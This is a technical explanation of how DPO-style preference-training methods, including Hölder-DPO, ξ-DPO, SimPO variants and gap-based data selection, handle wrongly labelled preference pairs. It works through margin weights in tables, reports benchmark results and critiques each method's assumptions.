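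Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO by reversing known labels. They used 10,000 pairs to train GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, reversing 10% to 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO achieved a higher average reward than every competing method at each noise level. They also trained two larger models on OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, with 40% of the labels reversed. The table shows the win rates from that test, as judged by GPT-4.

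| Method | Ministral 8B | NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| R-DPO (assumes a known error rate) | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO (reweights unusual pairs) | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

These tests favour the method. In the film-review experiment, Fujisawa and colleagues first discarded pairs whose true scores differed by 0.1 or less, so each reversed label was clearly wrong. Their theory also assumes that the correct model would give reversed labels a probability close to zero, which is false for close calls, where either label is plausible.

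Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many labels are wrong. The estimate is

1 − mean(p^a) · mean(p) / mean(p^(1 + a))

If 60% of pairs have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0, the estimate is 40%, as it should be. For the original Anthropic HH labels, the estimate was about 25%. Removing the pairs the method flagged improved the win rate of every method tested, and DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data.

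The improvement shows that the filter is useful, but the 25% figure is uncertain. In the film-review test with 40% of labels reversed, the estimate was 24% with a = 2 and 44% with a = 8. The formula also counts any variation in p as contamination. With a = 2, it gives an estimate of 9% for a dataset with no wrong labels in which half the pairs have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.95. Some of the flagged pairs in Anthropic HH may therefore be close calls. When Fujisawa and colleagues inspected flagged responses to harmful requests, they often found that both responses provided the requested information, so neither was clearly the right choice.

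### Three pairs under four methods

Suppose three pairs have DPO margins of −8, 0.2 and 8. The table shows each pair's weight under four methods, without the common factor β. For γ-PO, the three pairs form the batch, with γ_0 = 0.4 and τ = 10. For filtering, they belong to a large batch whose margins are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2, and the weight includes the chance that the filter keeps the pair.

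| Margin | DPO | γ-PO | DPO with β-DPO's filter | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.9997 | 0.9998 | 0.0003 | 0.0000007 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000007 |

All four methods give almost no weight to the pair with a margin of 8, so they differ mainly in how they treat the pair at −8. DPO and γ-PO give that pair about twice the weight of the pair at 0.2. Filtering almost always removes it, and Hölder-DPO gives it about two millionths of the weight of the pair at 0.2.

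The γ-PO targets are 0.392, 0.399 and 0.408. With a fixed target of 0.4, the weights would be the same to the precision shown. Most of the difference between γ-PO and DPO in the table therefore comes from having a target margin, not from adapting it.

If the label on the pair with a margin of −8 is wrong, much of DPO's update goes toward fitting an error. Under Hölder-DPO, the model learns almost nothing from that pair directly, so if the label is right, the ranking can improve only through updates for other pairs.

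### Selecting pairs with small gaps

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) compute each pair's implicit reward margin with an existing DPO-trained Llama 3 model and its reference model. They then train other models on only the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins.

In the DPO experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model was trained on four datasets. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge. SDPO is an earlier selection method that favours pairs with large margins and pairs that reward models rank with confidence.

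| Dataset | Smallest 10% | Random 10% | SDPO, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.7% |

If ordinary win rates are also counted, training on the selected pairs beat training on the full dataset in seven of eight comparisons. But training on a random 10% also beat the full dataset in four of the eight, so part of the gain may come from using less data. The advantage over random selection was about 1 point on each dataset. Selection also saved time on Skywork, where computing the margins and training on the selected pairs took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full dataset.

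The results were weaker for explicit reward models. The full data gave higher overall accuracy on three of the four datasets. On Skywork, selection reduced accuracy on reasoning questions from 83.5% to 61.4%.

Qi and colleagues argue that small margins are informative because, among non-negative margins, the logistic factor is largest at zero. But they rank pairs by signed margin, so the most negative margins come first. If the selecting model ranks more than a tenth of the pairs wrongly, every selected pair has a negative margin. The method then trains only on pairs that β-DPO and Hölder-DPO treat as suspect.

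There is some evidence that pairs with the lowest margins are less useful. On SHP, a reward model trained on the lowest 5% of pairs by margin had an accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10%. A shortage of data probably does not explain the difference, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and training on only 7,700 selected Skywork pairs gave an accuracy of 75.9%. However, the two datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is not conclusive.

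The selected pairs were still useful in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, which is known for noisy labels. Reward models reached 70.5% accuracy when trained on the selected 10% of pairs, 68.0% on a random 10% and 71.1% on all pairs. If most of the selected labels had been wrong, the selected pairs should have done worse than the random ones.

### How β changes both ends in SimPO

Choosing β in SimPO also changes which pairs count. Let d be the preferred response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's. *ξ-DPO* shows that the size of the gradient with respect to d is

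β · σ(γ − βd)

Increasing β multiplies this expression by a larger number but can also shrink the logistic factor. The table shows the result with γ = 0.

| d (nats per token) | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.62 | 9.93 |
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

Doubling β roughly doubles the weight of the wrongly ranked pair and cuts the weight of the well-separated pair by more than 80%. It also raises the weight of a pair with a small positive difference. When γ = 0, increasing β lowers a pair's weight only if its reward margin βd is above about 1.28.

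By this analysis, a larger β may have helped on high-gap data in β-DPO's experiments because it strengthens the correction of wrongly ranked pairs and filters out pairs that the model already separates well. A single β therefore cannot adjust one end of the distribution without affecting the other.

ξ-DPO, the method that the paper proposes, removes β by using the ratio described earlier: d divided by the absolute value of the sum of the two average log-probabilities. Writing R for this ratio and ξ for its target, the loss is

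(LeakyReLU(ξ − R))²

LeakyReLU leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, so pairs whose ratio exceeds ξ have almost no influence. The gradient computation treats the denominator of R as a constant.

With ξ = 0.35, for example, a pair with a ratio of 0.11 has a shortfall of 0.24. If the model reversed the ranking, the ratio would be −0.11 and the shortfall 0.46, so the gradient would be almost twice as large. The loss therefore still gives the most weight to wrongly ranked pairs, but this weight is bounded for a given denominator.

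ξ-DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO's across all four model and dataset combinations. The gain was much smaller on database queries with checkable answers, where accuracy was 69.0% for ξ-DPO and 68.7% for SimPO.

Pairs whose ratios have already passed the target, ξ, are best left alone. Without LeakyReLU, the squared loss pulls these ratios back down to ξ, and the win rate on one Llama 3 dataset fell from 57.5% to 21.7%. Replacing LeakyReLU with a function that ignores these pairs completely gave a win rate of 57.2%. In principle, IPO's squared loss also pulls such pairs back to its target.

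The best target depended on the dataset. The paper sets ξ at the 95th percentile of the initial ratios for pairs chosen by a strong reward model, and at the 99.9th for pairs chosen by a weaker one. On the Llama 3 dataset with the strong reward model, moving ξ from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile cut the win rate from 57.5% to 19.2% and led to repetitive output. On the Mistral dataset with the weaker one, the same change raised the win rate from 29.3% to 33.2%.

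According to the paper, strong positive signals help counteract unreliable labels but cause overfitting when the labels are already reliable. The experiment cannot isolate that effect, because raising ξ also requires a wider separation for every ordinary pair. That requirement could cause the repetitive output, much as a large γ harms SimPO.

The paper's "low-gap" and "high-gap" data do not always differ in their initial ratios. For Llama 3, the 95th percentile was 0.35 on the low-gap dataset and 0.33 on the high-gap one. The reliability of the labels may matter more than the size of the gaps.

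### Using information from annotators

Annotators can report how strongly they prefer a response, which gives evidence about a pair that does not depend on the model's own margin. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses these reports to set a target margin for each pair. It also learns a scale q for each prompt, between 0.5 and 2, to represent how noisy the comparisons are. In the version that performed best, the loss is

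−log σ((m − τk) / q)

where k is the strength that the annotator reported and τ converts it into a target margin. A large q makes the loss less sensitive to the distance from the target. With τk = 1, a pair with a margin of −8 has a weight of about 2 at q = 0.5 and 0.49 at q = 2. A pair with a margin of 8 has a weight of 0.000002 at q = 0.5 and 0.015 at q = 2. Noisy prompts therefore have less influence when the model ranks the pair wrongly, but continue to have some influence after the model ranks it correctly.

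One comparison cannot reveal the scale, because a small reward difference with little noise can imply the same preference as a large difference with more noise. Several comparisons of the same responses can reveal it if the reported strengths don't add up. For example, suppose annotators prefer A to B with strength 1 and B to C with strength 1. If they prefer A to C with strength 2, one set of scores fits all three strengths and the scale remains unknown. If they prefer A to C with strength 3, no set of scores fits, and the comparison model can determine the scale.

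Most prompts in the training data have only one pair of responses, so the method predicts q from features of the prompt. It trains five preliminary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and uses their margins on the remaining prompts to fit the scale, so that no policy is used to assess labels it was trained on. But q may still reflect the policies' mistakes rather than disagreement among annotators.

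With length normalisation, the method beat DPO in 68% of comparisons on 400 prompts and 65% on 800, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a Skywork reward model as the judge. Its responses were also shorter on average. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. These gains combine the effects of reported strengths, prompt scales and length normalisation.

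### Why the recommendations differ

A negative margin is stronger evidence of a wrong label in some datasets than in others. Let q now be the probability that annotators would prefer the response recorded as rejected, and let ε be the share of labels reversed by mistake. The chance that a given label is reversed is then

εq / (εq + (1 − ε)(1 − q))

If the implicit reward is well calibrated, a margin of −8 means that the probability q that an annotator would prefer the rejected response is 99.97%. If 10% of the dataset's labels are reversed, this pair's label is almost certainly one of them (99.7%). But DPO can exaggerate margins. If the true q is only 88%, which corresponds to a margin of −2, the chance that the label is reversed is 45%, or 7% if only 1% of the dataset's labels are reversed. A pair worth removing from a noisy dataset could therefore be worth keeping in a clean one.

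This may explain why Hölder-DPO helped when researchers reversed up to 40% of the labels, while selecting low-margin pairs helped on datasets with more reliable labels. It doesn't fully explain the results on Anthropic's data. Removing pairs with low implied probabilities improved DPO there, but training a reward model on low-margin pairs also worked better than training on random ones. The two studies used different models to compute the margins and different measures of success, so they may not have selected the same pairs.

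Neither filtering nor a redescending loss can distinguish pairs at the start of training, because all DPO margins start at zero. Reversed labels can be detected only after the model has learned a contradictory pattern from the other pairs. If training continues long enough, a large model may memorise the wrong labels, which makes their margins positive.

SimPO margins carry even less information about the labels before training. In all four datasets that *ξ-DPO* examined, the median ratio was about zero, so the starting model ranked roughly half of the pairs against their labels. If the annotations are reasonably accurate, most of those labels must be correct. A negative margin at that stage often means only that the preferred response contains less predictable text.

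Developers could find out what negative margins mean in their own data by collecting new labels for a sample of pairs that have them. If annotators usually reverse the original label, filtering or a redescending loss is appropriate. If they usually confirm it, the model still has the most to learn from those pairs.
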